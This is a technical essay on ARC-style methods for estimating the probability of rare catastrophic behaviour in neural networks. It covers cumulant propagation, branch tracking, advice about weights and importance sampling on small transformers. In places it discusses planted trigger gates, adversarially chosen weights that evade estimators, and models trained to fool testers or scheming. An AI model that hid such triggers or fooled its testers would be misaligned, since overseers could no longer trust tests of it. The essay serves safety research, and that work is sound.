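The test most relevant to rare modes used networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers. Each final unit output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was the probability of exceeding 3. Wu and colleagues ran 205 random seeds and grouped the results by the size of this probability. Third-order propagation kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, where N = 5,695 is the number of samples that take about as much computation. It outperformed all the baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

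If the unit's input is close to Gaussian, a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ puts the threshold about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. The threshold in the gate example was 719 standard deviations away, so this test reached only the edge of the bulk of the distribution.

### Why a few cumulants are enough for random weights

Each neuron in a wide random network receives a weighted sum of many outputs, none of which dominates. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to Gaussian whatever the distributions of the individual outputs. Summing n independent terms of equal size and rescaling the sum to variance 1 divides the third cumulant by √n and the higher cumulants by even more.

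For a ReLU with standard Gaussian input, the rescaled third cumulant is 1.64. For a sum of 256 independent such ReLUs, it is 1.64/16, or about 0.1. This is small enough to treat as a correction to a Gaussian, as the algorithm does.

The same argument is nearly useless for rare gates. The gate above has a third cumulant of about 3,800, so a sum of 256 independent copies still has a third cumulant of 237. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.4 billion gates.

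With random weights, many neurons are also unlikely to combine to produce a rare event. This would require large weights in the right places and a threshold far from ordinary activity, and random sampling doesn't favor that combination.

### Trained and adversarially chosen weights

Training removes this protection because it selects weights for their combined effect. The Alignment Research Center warned in its 2024 proposal that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its catastrophe probability. It illustrated the problem with logical formulas, such as one with 100 conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three true-or-false variables has the value the condition specifies. A random assignment satisfies each condition with probability 7/8. If the conditions are treated as independent, the probability of satisfying the whole formula is (7/8)¹⁰⁰,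 or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

The estimate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ is exactly the right average for formulas chosen at random. But suppose someone picked a formula in which a single variable appears in all 100 conditions, and setting it to true satisfies every one. Half of all assignments make it true, so the formula holds at least half the time, and the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 300,000.

Selecting a neural network's weights can make its high-order cumulants the largest. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center encountered this problem in networks with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work for these networks, because with the worst choice of second-layer weights, the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

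A simple function shows how this can happen. With enough hidden neurons and suitable biases, second-layer weights can make a network's output closely follow the fourth Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, where z is one of the inputs. The individual neurons' contributions to the constant, linear and quadratic Hermite terms then cancel. After rescaling to variance 1, the first four cumulants of the output are 0, 1, 14.7 and 636. The output exceeds 10 on about one input in 800, but for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, that probability is 8 × 10⁻²⁴. This function has no trigger and no separate mode. A trained network could contain many such combinations of neurons.

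An adversary can choose the weights so that the low-order cumulants look normal. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained or adversarially chosen networks will probably need information about how the weights were produced, either from a record of training or from the adversary's selection process.

The Alignment Research Center takes a large discrepancy between a trained network's true average output and the estimate for random weights as a sign that the network has some structure the estimator missed. The gate in the example changes the output too little to be noticed this way. It moves the mean by 5 × 10⁻⁸, while the typical error of third-order propagation at width 256 is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴, as calculated earlier. The comparison also requires measuring the true average, which is subject to the sampling limit.

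There is some evidence that low-order cumulants can describe the ordinary behavior of trained networks. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues used covariance propagation in 2022 to train small image classifiers. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They used means and covariances to estimate the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs, without running the networks on sample inputs, and adjusted the weights to reduce it. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting point. The average squared difference reflects the bulk of the outputs, so success on this task is little evidence that low-order cumulants capture rare modes.

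### A network that computes the same thing twice

Even a method that described each layer very well could fail by forgetting how the layers relate. The Alignment Research Center gives an example that it credits to Thomas Read. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no pattern that the estimator can detect. The network has two layers:

- The first layer takes an input x and outputs the pair (x, h(x)).
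- The second layer takes a pair (x, y), computes h(x) again, and outputs 1 if the result equals y.

The network always outputs 1, because h(x) always equals itself. After the first layer, however, the estimator has to describe the joint distribution of x and h(x). It can't detect the relation between them, so it treats h(x) as an independent coin flip. At the second layer, it compares this flip with a new one and assumes they agree half the time, so its estimate is 0.5 instead of the true value, 1.

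Parity gives a version in terms of cumulants. Suppose x consists of ten independent random signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and h(x) is their product, which is +1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. Any ten of these eleven quantities are independent, so the lowest-order joint cumulant that reveals the relation is the one of order 11, which involves all of them. An estimator that tracks cumulants only up to order four, or even ten, would treat the product as another independent random sign.

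The error can also make a certainty look like a rare event. Suppose a model acts catastrophically when twenty such comparisons, each with its own function h, all come out equal. They always do, but the layer-by-layer method would estimate the probability as 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A single test run would reveal the behavior. If the same comparisons mattered only after a rare trigger, ordinary tests would miss it, and the estimate would be about a million times too low, in addition to any error the trigger caused.

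The natural remedy is to model all the layers together. An estimator that detected that both layers compute h(x) could treat h(x) as one coin flip and get the right answer. But joint models also have a difficulty, illustrated by an example that the Alignment Research Center attributes to Eric Neyman. Suppose a function with N possible inputs is equally likely to output 0 on every input or to output 1 on exactly one, and no efficient method can tell which. A sensible estimate of its average output is 1/(2N).

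A model can't give this estimate if it allows only combinations of activations that some real input would produce. Such a model is equivalent to a distribution over inputs, so it can assign a probability above zero only if that distribution includes the special input, and nobody knows whether that input exists. A model that allows impossible combinations can give the estimate, but it is inaccurate on any network that checks its own activations for consistency, because it assigns some probability to those checks failing.

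This led the Alignment Research Center to suggest tracking properties such as moments without requiring that a distribution with those properties exist. Cumulant propagation already works this way, so it can produce negative estimates for the average of a square.

### Progress on trained networks

For networks with one wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, the Alignment Research Center reported partial progress in 2025. It again used Hermite polynomials, this time to write the value that enters the final activation function as a polynomial in the inputs. Each cumulant of that value is then an infinite sum of products of the polynomial's coefficients. The estimator would receive the coefficients as advice, and the Center believes these could be learned alongside ordinary training. The remaining problem was to compute the sum efficiently. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer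 is enormous compared with the input, but the Center was still looking for a faster method for layers that are merely large.

Very small trained networks are also difficult. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as challenging test cases for fully understanding a network. By contrast, cumulant propagation works well on a random network of width 256 with four hidden layers, which has about 330,000 weights. Whether the weights were trained evidently matters more than how many there are.

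In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview published in June 2026, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it still did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator must be given information about structure in the weights. It added that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign for the whole approach.

The Alignment Research Center's public contest to improve its algorithms, launched in 2026, also uses random networks. The first main round made them harder by increasing their depth from 8 to 32 layers at width 256, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), an announcement from the contest's host. Entrants may use 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough for roughly 65,000 runs of such a network. If the conjecture about depth is right, the added layers multiply the error of covariance propagation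 by 16 and that of third-order propagation by 64. A better algorithm for deep random networks would be a real advance, but it could win the contest and still be unable to detect any planted gates.

As of November 12, 2026, the blog of ARC listed no later results on trained networks.

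## Tracking the rare branch separately

The estimator in the last section lost the gate because it replaced the gate's output with a single Gaussian. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, treats the Gaussian family as one of many convenient families of distributions. After each layer, the projection step replaces the exact result with the closest member of the chosen family. Covariance propagation measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the approximation's.

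A richer family of distributions can represent the gate. The most direct choice is a mixture in which each branch has its own weight and cumulants.

### One set of cumulants per branch

The law of total cumulance connects the cumulants of the branches to those of the whole distribution. For the first two orders it reads

overall mean = average of the branch means

overall variance = average of the branch variances + variance of the branch means

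where every branch counts in proportion to its weight. The third cumulant has three terms: the average of the branches' third cumulants, the third cumulant of the branch means, and three times the covariance between branch means and branch variances.

A rare mode with a weight of one in a million, 10 standard deviations from a bulk of equal width, raises the overall variance from 1 to 1.0001. The rare mode can't be recovered from that variance alone, since a single Gaussian could have the same variance. An estimator therefore has to separate the branches at the gate that creates them and keep them separate afterwards.

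Take the earlier gate, which outputs max(Z − 5, 0) for a standard Gaussian Z.

| Branch | Weight | Mean output | Variance of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate closed | 0.9999997 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate open | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.187 | 0.0327 |

The next unit fires when the gate's output exceeds 0.1. It never fires in the closed branch. In the open branch it fires 59% of the time, because 59% of the inputs with Z above 5 also have Z above 5.1. The product is

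2.87 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.592 = 1.70 × 10⁻⁷

which is the true probability. The single Gaussian put it around 10⁻¹¹²⁰⁰⁰.

The estimator needs the exact shape of the open branch to get exactly 59%. If it keeps only that branch's mean and variance and treats the branch as Gaussian, it gets 68%, and the final answer is 1.96 × 10⁻⁷. That is 15% too high, which hardly matters for a safety test, so two cumulants are enough here if the estimator tracks them separately for the open branch.

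Splitting also works when a later unit adds the gate's output to ordinary activity. Suppose a unit's input is 50 times the gate's output plus an independent standard Gaussian. The input's overall mean and variance are almost exactly 0 and 1, so approximating it as a single Gaussian gives a 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ probability of exceeding 8. The true probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. In the open branch, the input has a mean of 9.3 and a standard deviation of 9.1, and treating that branch as Gaussian gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

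When a gate opens, the distribution of the other neurons changes too. A neuron whose correlation with Z is 0.6 averages 0 over all inputs but 0.6 × 5.19 = 3.1 when the gate is open, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.81. Wu notes that computing the weight of such a branch and its new means and covariances takes only about n² operations for a Gaussian over n variables.

### Choosing which branches to keep

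Tracking branches separately is difficult because there can be so many. Each ReLU is either on or off, so k of them create up to 2ᵏ branches. For a single layer of 256 neurons, that is up to 2²⁵⁶ branches, too many to list.

Many of the possible on-off patterns of a network's neurons never occur. Wu studied very small recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second largest. For a list of three numbers and three hidden neurons, there are 512 on-off patterns. Combining them with the six possible choices of largest and second-largest number gives 3,072 regions of input space. Of these, 97.7% are empty because their conditions contradict each other, which leaves about 70. The ten largest contain nearly all the inputs that the network gets right.

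Wu's method for larger cases, Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning, goes through the neurons one by one:

1. Split every branch into one where the neuron is on and one where it is off.
2. Compute the weight, means and covariances of both halves, treating each as a Gaussian.
3. Keep the 10,000 heaviest branches, discard the rest, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

Wu used the resulting estimate of accuracy as a training objective for 16 networks with fewer than 100 parameters each. Training on the estimate produced higher accuracy than ordinary training in 11 of them, though a smoothed accuracy measure computed from samples did better in 13 of the 16. In the model that Wu describes in the most detail, the estimate stayed many percentage points below the true accuracy.

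Keeping the heaviest branches is the wrong rule for finding a rare mode. Suppose 14 ordinary neurons are each on half the time, independently. They create 16,384 branches with a weight of 6 × 10⁻⁵ each, all of which outweigh the open-gate branch, so Step 3 would discard it. The rescaling makes matters worse because it treats the discarded branches as if they behaved like the ones that remain. Sampling relies on the same assumption.

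A more cautious estimator would report the total weight of the branches it discards. If the calculations within the remaining branches are accurate, the catastrophe probability can exceed the estimate by at most that total. But to rule out a catastrophe probability of one in a million, the estimator could discard at most a millionth of all the weight. With 20 independent neurons that are each on half the time, every branch weighs 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimator could discard only one of about a million branches.

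Engineers who track moving objects from noisy measurements have a similar problem. Their Gaussian-sum filters represent the uncertain position as a mixture of Gaussians, split a component where a single Gaussian fits poorly, and then drop low-weight components or merge similar ones. The law of total cumulance gives the mean and variance of a merged component. Filters commonly choose mergers that add little KL divergence. Merging the standard rare mode (one in a million, 10 standard deviations away) into the bulk adds only about 0.000035, so the filter would merge it almost immediately. A tracking filter can recover from this mistake when the next measurement arrives, but an estimator that works from the weights alone has no later measurements to correct it.

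A more sensible ranking would multiply a branch's weight by the probability that it ends in a catastrophe. That probability depends on later layers, which the estimator hasn't reached yet. Wu suggests passing information through the network in both directions, and using a measure of closeness that emphasizes the regions that matter for the final estimate. The thesis leaves both ideas to future work.

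The estimator could also split only on gates that rarely open and keep the Gaussian approximation for ordinary neurons. With 1,000 independent gates like the one above, it would need 1,001 branches: one with every gate closed and one for each gate open alone. It could omit the other combinations because the probability that two or more gates are open is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ for at least one. This saving disappears if gates tend to open together, which a catastrophe may require.

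### Multiplying the probabilities of less rare features

If a catastrophe requires several features at once, an estimator might avoid listing branches by multiplying the features' probabilities. The Alignment Research Center's example had three independent conditions with probability 10⁻⁶ each, for a product of 10⁻¹⁸. In a more extreme case from its 2024 proposal, the detector flags an action that is too large in 20 directions at once. If a different feature controls each direction, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred, the product is 10⁻⁴⁰.

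The individual probabilities alone don't justify such numbers. Three events of probability 10⁻⁶ can occur together with any probability from zero to 10⁻⁶, depending on how they overlap. Checking the features in pairs wouldn't be enough either. Suppose that each of the 20 features is active on about 1% of inputs, that a common cause activates all of them on one input in a million, and that they are otherwise independent. Each pair then has a correlation of only about 0.0001, but the joint probability is one in a million, 10³⁴ times the product of the individual probabilities.

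When the dependence is visible in the weights, the estimator can multiply conditional probabilities instead. Suppose two gates open above 5 and their inputs have a correlation of 0.6. Assuming independence gives a probability of 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ that both are open. But when the first gate is open, the second gate's input has a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.81, as calculated above, so it exceeds 5 about 1% of the time. The joint probability is therefore 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, which is 34,000 times higher.

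Wu's pruning method calculates the weight of each branch in this way, one condition at a time. The weights depend on the order of the conditions. They are also always above zero, because a Gaussian assigns some probability to every region, so an estimator of this kind could assign a small risk to a combination of conditions that can never occur.

The thesis also tests an independence assumption on small language models. For 65,536 random inputs, the method records the activations just before the output and splits each vector into its component along one chosen direction and the remainder. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines every component with every remainder to make about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would make the model write a given rare token.

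The reduction in samples depends on how much each part contributes to the event. If the parts are independent Gaussians of equal variance and the token appears when their sum is large, an event of probability p takes about 1/√p samples, or a thousand instead of a million for p = 10⁻⁶. If only one part matters, there is no reduction. On real tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the average Itakura–Saito loss was 1.70 for the one-layer model and 2.16 for the four-layer model, compared with 2.49 and 2.62 for the best constant guess. Importance sampling did better. Using many more samples improved the method only up to a point, and Wu attributes the remaining error to the independence assumption.

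Matolcsi objected that even perfect knowledge of the weights leaves correlations in the inputs unaccounted for, such as prompts that are untrue, unnecessary and unkind at the same time. The Center replied that an estimate need only reflect "what the model knows". In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi calls this position reasonable but finds "what the model knows" hard to define. It could refer to probabilities that training has implicitly built into the weights, though Matolcsi reports being unable to explain what that means after a year at the Center. It could also refer to a probability that a scheming model uses when it plans. That information would lie in a single episode of planning, and Matolcsi doubts that propagating distributions through the network would help to extract it.

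The Center's more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* allows another answer. It argues that an estimator may use samples to learn about the inputs, because training may have shaped the model to fool its testers, but nothing has shaped the data to do so. One would sample prompts to measure how often unkind ones are also untrue, then work out from the weights what the model does with prompts that are both.

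This can be far more efficient than running the model on the same samples. Suppose Z has a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean that happens to be 0. With 10,000 samples of Z, one can estimate the mean to within about 0.01, and then estimate how often the gate opens with a relative error of about 5%. Counting openings in the same samples gives a relative error of about 1,900%. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that Z is Gaussian out to five standard deviations, which nobody could check with 10,000 samples. The corresponding assumption for real prompts would be much harder to defend, and according to the overview, the Center has spent very little time on such problems.

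### Independent linear features

Multiplication is safer if the estimator looks for features that really are independent. In the Alignment Research Center's 2024 proposal, Mark Xu describes a layer's activations as a sum

activations = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a fixed direction, and each a is a random strength with its own distribution, independent of the others. The number of features m may exceed the number of neurons.

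A description of this kind can represent a rare mode compactly. Suppose one feature's strength is 10 on one in a million inputs and 0 otherwise. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, storing that feature takes 4,096 numbers for the direction, plus one for the weight and one for the separation. Cumulants of independent terms add, so these numbers determine the feature's contribution to the joint cumulants of every order.

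Sparse autoencoders learn their features from samples, which probably contain no catastrophic inputs. Xu's method instead calculates each layer's features from the previous layer's. It looks for the set of features with the smallest KL divergence from what the network computes, optimizing a bound because the divergence can't be evaluated exactly. Because the method uses no samples, it can in principle respond to events that no sample would contain.

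In practice the response would be weak. KL divergence is an average over all inputs, and including the standard rare mode improves it by only 0.000035, as the merging example showed. Modeling a correlation of 0.1 between two ordinary neurons improves it by 0.005, about 140 times as much. Even modeling a correlation of 0.0084 would improve it as much as including the entire mode. With a limited number of features, the optimization would use them for thousands of such trivial regularities first. The "lethality" feature from the proposal has this problem because it matters only in the tail.

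### Advice about which cumulants to track

Someone who knows where the structure is could give the estimator advice about it. The Alignment Research Center suggests that this advice could name particular covariances or third-order correlations to track. The estimator would set the others to zero as usual.

The parity example shows how much a good hint can help. Only a joint cumulant of order eleven reveals the relation, and a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 10³² cumulants of that order, too many to search. But an estimator given the right eleven neurons needs to track only one extra number.

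The Center wants the advice to be at most about as long as the list of the network's weights. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a random network should need no advice, and a structured network with a trillion parameters should need roughly a trillion parameters of advice.

That allows cheating, because the advice could just state the final answer. The Center therefore requires the same advice to work for many questions about the network, with an average error over randomly chosen questions that is competitive with sampling. But an estimator could meet this standard and still be wrong about catastrophes if few of the questions concern them. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* accepts that a very specific question may need additional advice that is as long as the question itself. A catastrophe detector is such a question, and it may itself be a large network.

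There also has to be a way to find useful advice. The Center plans to build the advice during training, using a second algorithm that monitors every step and updates the advice as the weights change. This algorithm may take about as much time as the training, which would double the total computation. The Center considers that a small drawback.

The estimator would have to use such advice without verifying it. Suppose the training procedure tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. An algorithm with access to the search can report that the result is unusual, but there may be no short proof of it. The Center thinks unverifiable advice is acceptable here because its accuracy guarantee would cover the whole procedure that produces the advice. This guarantee would again hold only on average over the randomness of training.

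### Negative estimates from incomplete tracking

In an earlier example, setting an untracked sixth cumulant to zero made the average of a square negative. The same can happen when advice names only some of the covariances. The 2022 paper that introduced cumulant propagation gives a case with three variables X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The advice names two covariances, both equal to 0.9: that of X and Y, and that of Y and Z. The covariance of X and Z isn't on the list, so the estimator sets it to zero. It then calculates

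E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2

The zero covariance is a mistake. Two variables that both correlate so strongly with Y must also correlate with each other, and their covariance must be at least 0.62.

The problem grows with the number of variables. Consider a chain of 100 variables, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with the next. If the estimator ignores all other pairs, it estimates the variance of their alternating sum as 100 − 1.8 × 99 = −78.2.

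Negative variance estimates are especially a problem for rare events. A negative variance has no real standard deviation, so the estimator can't use it to measure how far away a threshold is. Rounding the variance up to zero would treat the quantity as a constant, and the estimator would then assign zero probability to exceeding any threshold above that constant. The paper's other objection is that rounding discards everything the estimator has learned.

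For covariances, there are two better repairs. One is to track all of them, and the other is to fill in the missing covariance with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, its value under the least informative distribution that fits the tracked numbers. The second repair changes the estimate for the three variables to 0.42, and it is fast when the tracked pairs form a chain or a tree. For higher cumulants, the paper offers no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown, and in some cases no least informative distribution exists. The earlier example with a fourth moment of 100 is such a case, because an even rarer and more distant mode always fits a little better.

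An explicit mixture can't produce a negative variance, because every branch is a valid probability distribution. This is a good reason to look for advice that describes a distribution rather than listing separate cumulants.

### Selected structure and randomness in the weights

The Alignment Research Center has proposed advice of this form, which would describe a distribution over weights rather than the activations. The trained network would look like a typical random draw from that distribution, so the estimator would treat as random only what training left random.

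Suppose training has added one component to a random 256 × 256 weight matrix. This component responds to one direction in the input and writes along another in the output. Two vectors of 256 numbers describe it completely, and the estimator can handle the random matrix's 65,536 entries with the methods for random networks. If the component feeds a gate, the advice also supplies the direction to watch.

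In the Center's own example, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a rough analysis predicts 50%. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The advice should then be that only the first ten bits matter. It can leave out the 49%, which has no deeper explanation, because the estimator can compute that figure by checking all 1,024 combinations. Detecting the same discrepancy by sampling would take around 10,000 runs.

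A rare mode fits this scheme if training selected it. A gate that opens only on a trigger would be very unlikely to arise in random weights, so a short description of how the weights arose should account for it. The Center argues that such a description must exist because training is an efficient procedure that had all the necessary information.

A short description of a network can be useless in practice. AlphaZero learned board games without training data, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, but using that description would mean repeating the whole training. For this reason, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests a series of programs, each longer but faster to run than the last. ARC also doubts that compressing the weights is quite the right goal, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is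 hard to invert, and the structure that matters might then be in the scrambled result.

The most developed case is the network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, for which the advice consists of Hermite coefficients. The fourth Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, shows why these are useful. Its only nonzero coefficient is the one of degree four, so an estimator that discarded high-order terms would lose the function entirely. That coefficient determines every cumulant of the output. The variance is 4! = 24. The third cumulant is 24³/2³ = 1,728, the number of ways to connect three copies of the polynomial so that each pair shares two links. After the output is rescaled to variance 1, the third cumulant becomes the 14.7 of the earlier example.

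With many inputs, each coefficient becomes an array of many numbers, and the Center is looking for a way to drop negligible terms from the infinite sum early. A term can contribute much only if every array in it is large in a suitable sense, so the calculation can drop a term as soon as a small array appears.

The advice can hold all the necessary coefficients only when the estimator is competing with fewer samples than there are hidden neurons. This severely limits the guarantee for rare events. Sampling needs more than a million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million probability with a relative error below 100%, so guaranteeing the same accuracy this way would require a hidden layer with more than a million neurons.

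## Changing the input distribution so that the mode becomes common

The estimators in the last two sections leave the input distribution unchanged, so the mode stays rare. One can instead change the distribution until the mode is common, study the mode there, and then correct for the change.

### Exponential reweighting

A standard way to make the mode common is to multiply the probability of every output X by e^(sX) and then rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1. The number s controls how strongly the new distribution favors high outputs, and s = 0 changes nothing.

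Take the usual example of a mode with ε = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 10, as wide as its Gaussian bulk. Reweighting moves the centers of both Gaussians up by s and multiplies the odds of the mode by e^(sΔ). The mode's new share of the distribution is

εe^(sΔ) / (1 − ε + εe^(sΔ))

At s = 1, e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the share is 0.022/1.022, or about 2%. It reaches one half when e^(10s) is a million, at s = 1.38.

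| s | Mode's share | Mean with the mode | Mean without it | Typical error of 1,000 reweighted samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.00001 | 0 | 3,200% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 1.22 | 1 | 33% |
| 1.38 | 50% | 6.3 | 1.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 11.98 | 2 | 17% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 14 | 4 | 1,450% |

The last column is for importance sampling, explained below. At s = 2, the mean is 11.98 with the mode and 2 without it. The ordinary mean differs by only 0.00001 with and without the mode.

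The reweighted mean is still a first-order statistic, but it depends on the original cumulants of every order:

reweighted mean = κ₁ + κ₂s + κ₃s²/2 + κ₄s³/6 + …

At s = 2, the first four cumulants of the example give a reweighted mean of 2.016, but the true value is 11.98. For this mixture the series converges only when s is below about 1.42, so an estimator that stores cumulants can't recover the reweighted mean at s = 2 by summing this series, however many it stores.

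Reweighting existing samples doesn't help if none of them came from the mode. One has to draw new samples from the changed distribution or calculate its mean from the model's weights. Reweighting by e^(sX) also requires the bulk to have light enough tails. If the bulk follows a t-distribution, the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every s above zero, so the reweighted distribution doesn't exist.

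### Importance sampling

Importance sampling turns samples from a changed distribution q into an estimate for the original distribution p. It uses the identity

P(event under p) = average, over draws x from q, of [p(x)/q(x)] × 1(event)

where 1(event) is 1 if the event happens at x and 0 otherwise. A draw that q makes a thousand times more likely counts for only a thousandth. The average is correct for any q that can produce every case of the event that p can produce.

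In the example with s = 1.38, an output of 10 gets a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. With a thousand draws from the changed distribution, the estimated probability of exceeding 8 has a typical relative error of 10%. Sampling from the original distribution would take about 110 million draws to reach the same accuracy.

Changing the distribution too much can ruin the estimate. At s = 4, the mode's outputs center on 14, but nearly all of its original outputs lie between 8 and 12, where only about 2% of the new draws fall. Those few draws have very large weights, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many of them are drawn. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton warns that a search that finds only a tiny subset of the rare cases has the same problem, because it produces huge ratios, which add variance. The best q makes every case of the event more likely by the same factor and excludes everything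 else, but building it exactly would require already knowing the probability being estimated.

### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, to compare importance sampling with extrapolation from ordinary samples. Each model always chose the token with the highest logit, so its output depended only on the input. The rare event was the model choosing a particular target token.

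The inputs came from eight simple distributions in which every token is independent of the others. One distribution produces random hexadecimal characters, another random English words, and another Python tokens that end with a colon. Each distribution had 256 targets with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. Even a target with probability 10⁻⁵ appears less than once, on average, in that many runs.

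Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running the models on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times, so these estimates are uncertain by roughly half for the rarest targets.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling keeps the input tokens independent but makes some of them more likely. It scores each possible token at each position by using the gradient to estimate how much the token would raise the target's logit on average. It then multiplies the token's probability by e^(score/T), where T is an adjustable temperature. For example, a token with a 1% chance and a score/T of 3 rises to about 17% if its competitors all score zero.

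This treats each token's effect as a separate contribution. It works poorly if the target's logit is high only when, say, the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling avoids the problem by reweighting whole inputs:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(target logit/T)

This is the exponential reweighting from above, with the target's logit as X and 1/T as s. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it uses the gradient to propose a promising replacement for one token, then accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q.

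The other two methods run the model only on ordinary inputs. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, described in the last section, splits each activation vector into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then splits them along the direction of the shortest vector that would make the model choose the target. According to Hilton, the method grew out of the Gaussian model of the logits that missed the tails, and most of the benefit came from splitting the vectors in two. Sorting one set of parts lets the method count the successes among 4.3 billion combinations in little more time than it takes to read the 65,536 samples.

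Gaussian Logit Difference is the simplest method. For each input, it records the target's logit minus the highest logit. It fits a Gaussian to the mean and standard deviation of these differences, then uses the fraction of the Gaussian above zero to estimate the probability that the model chooses the target. If the differences had a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, zero would be five standard deviations above the mean and the estimate would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The Gaussian can only be a rough description, because the real difference never exceeds zero and equals zero exactly when the model chooses the target.

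The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports a clear ranking, with both kinds of importance sampling first, Quadratic Logit Decomposition next, and Gaussian Logit Difference last. Gaussian Logit Difference barely beat the best constant guess, which assigns every target the same probability. Importance sampling with independent tokens did better on the smaller models, and the random-walk version did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results varied a good deal among the eight input distributions.

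The result for the Gaussian is the most direct test of the report's central claim on trained language models. It is worse than it looks, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each estimate x to axᶜ + b before scoring, which would have corrected a Gaussian that was too low by a constant factor. The Gaussian still barely beat a constant estimate, so the mean and variance of the logit difference evidently provided little information about which targets were more likely than others.

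These were not planted backdoors, though. A target token could have the highest logit because several ordinary influences happened to raise it at once, which makes the event more like a far tail than a separate mode. This also helps importance sampling, because the target's logit rises gradually as an input gets closer to producing it.

The setup is artificial in other ways. A developer who worried about a single token could block it, but the behaviors that matter involve long stretches of text or actions in the world. Independently sampled tokens also make poor prompts. The Alignment Research Center notes that the formal definition is broader than it seems. For example, "the model writes buggy code" becomes a well-defined event if one asks a second model whether the code contains bugs and checks whether its answer ends with "yes". Estimating the probability of such an event is much harder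 than defining it.

### Estimating without an example

Importance sampling needs at least one positive example, meaning an input on which the rare behavior occurs. Without one, every term in the average is zero and so is the estimate. The Alignment Research Center therefore still prefers methods that don't need examples, although those methods performed worse in this experiment.

Its argument uses a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

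The other reason concerns training. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated catastrophe probability. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the catastrophe and training on them, as developers already do in adversarial training. An estimate that needs no such inputs would let them train against behavior that nobody has managed to provoke.

A tester may also find it easier to choose a distribution than a single input. In Hilton's 2032 example, a tester who fakes newspaper articles from the future doesn't know who will be president, but can draw the name and other details at random. The resulting distribution may include an article that would convince the model.

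That article might be far too rare to sample. Hilton hopes an estimator could instead detect from the weights that three neurons each respond to one such detail and that the model misbehaves when all three are active. The estimate would then be above zero even though nobody had found an article that activates all three. No experiment has yet shown this working on a language model.

### Rare turns in the model's own sampling

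In Wu and Hilton's experiment, all the randomness came from the input, whereas in the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires three unusual turns in the model's reasoning, each with a 1% chance, it comes from the model's own sampling.

Importance sampling could raise the chance of each turn to 50%. One run in eight would then follow the whole chain, and each such run would have a weight of 0.02³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying one in eight by this weight gives one in a million, the chain's true probability. With 1,000 runs, the estimate would have a typical relative error of about 8%.

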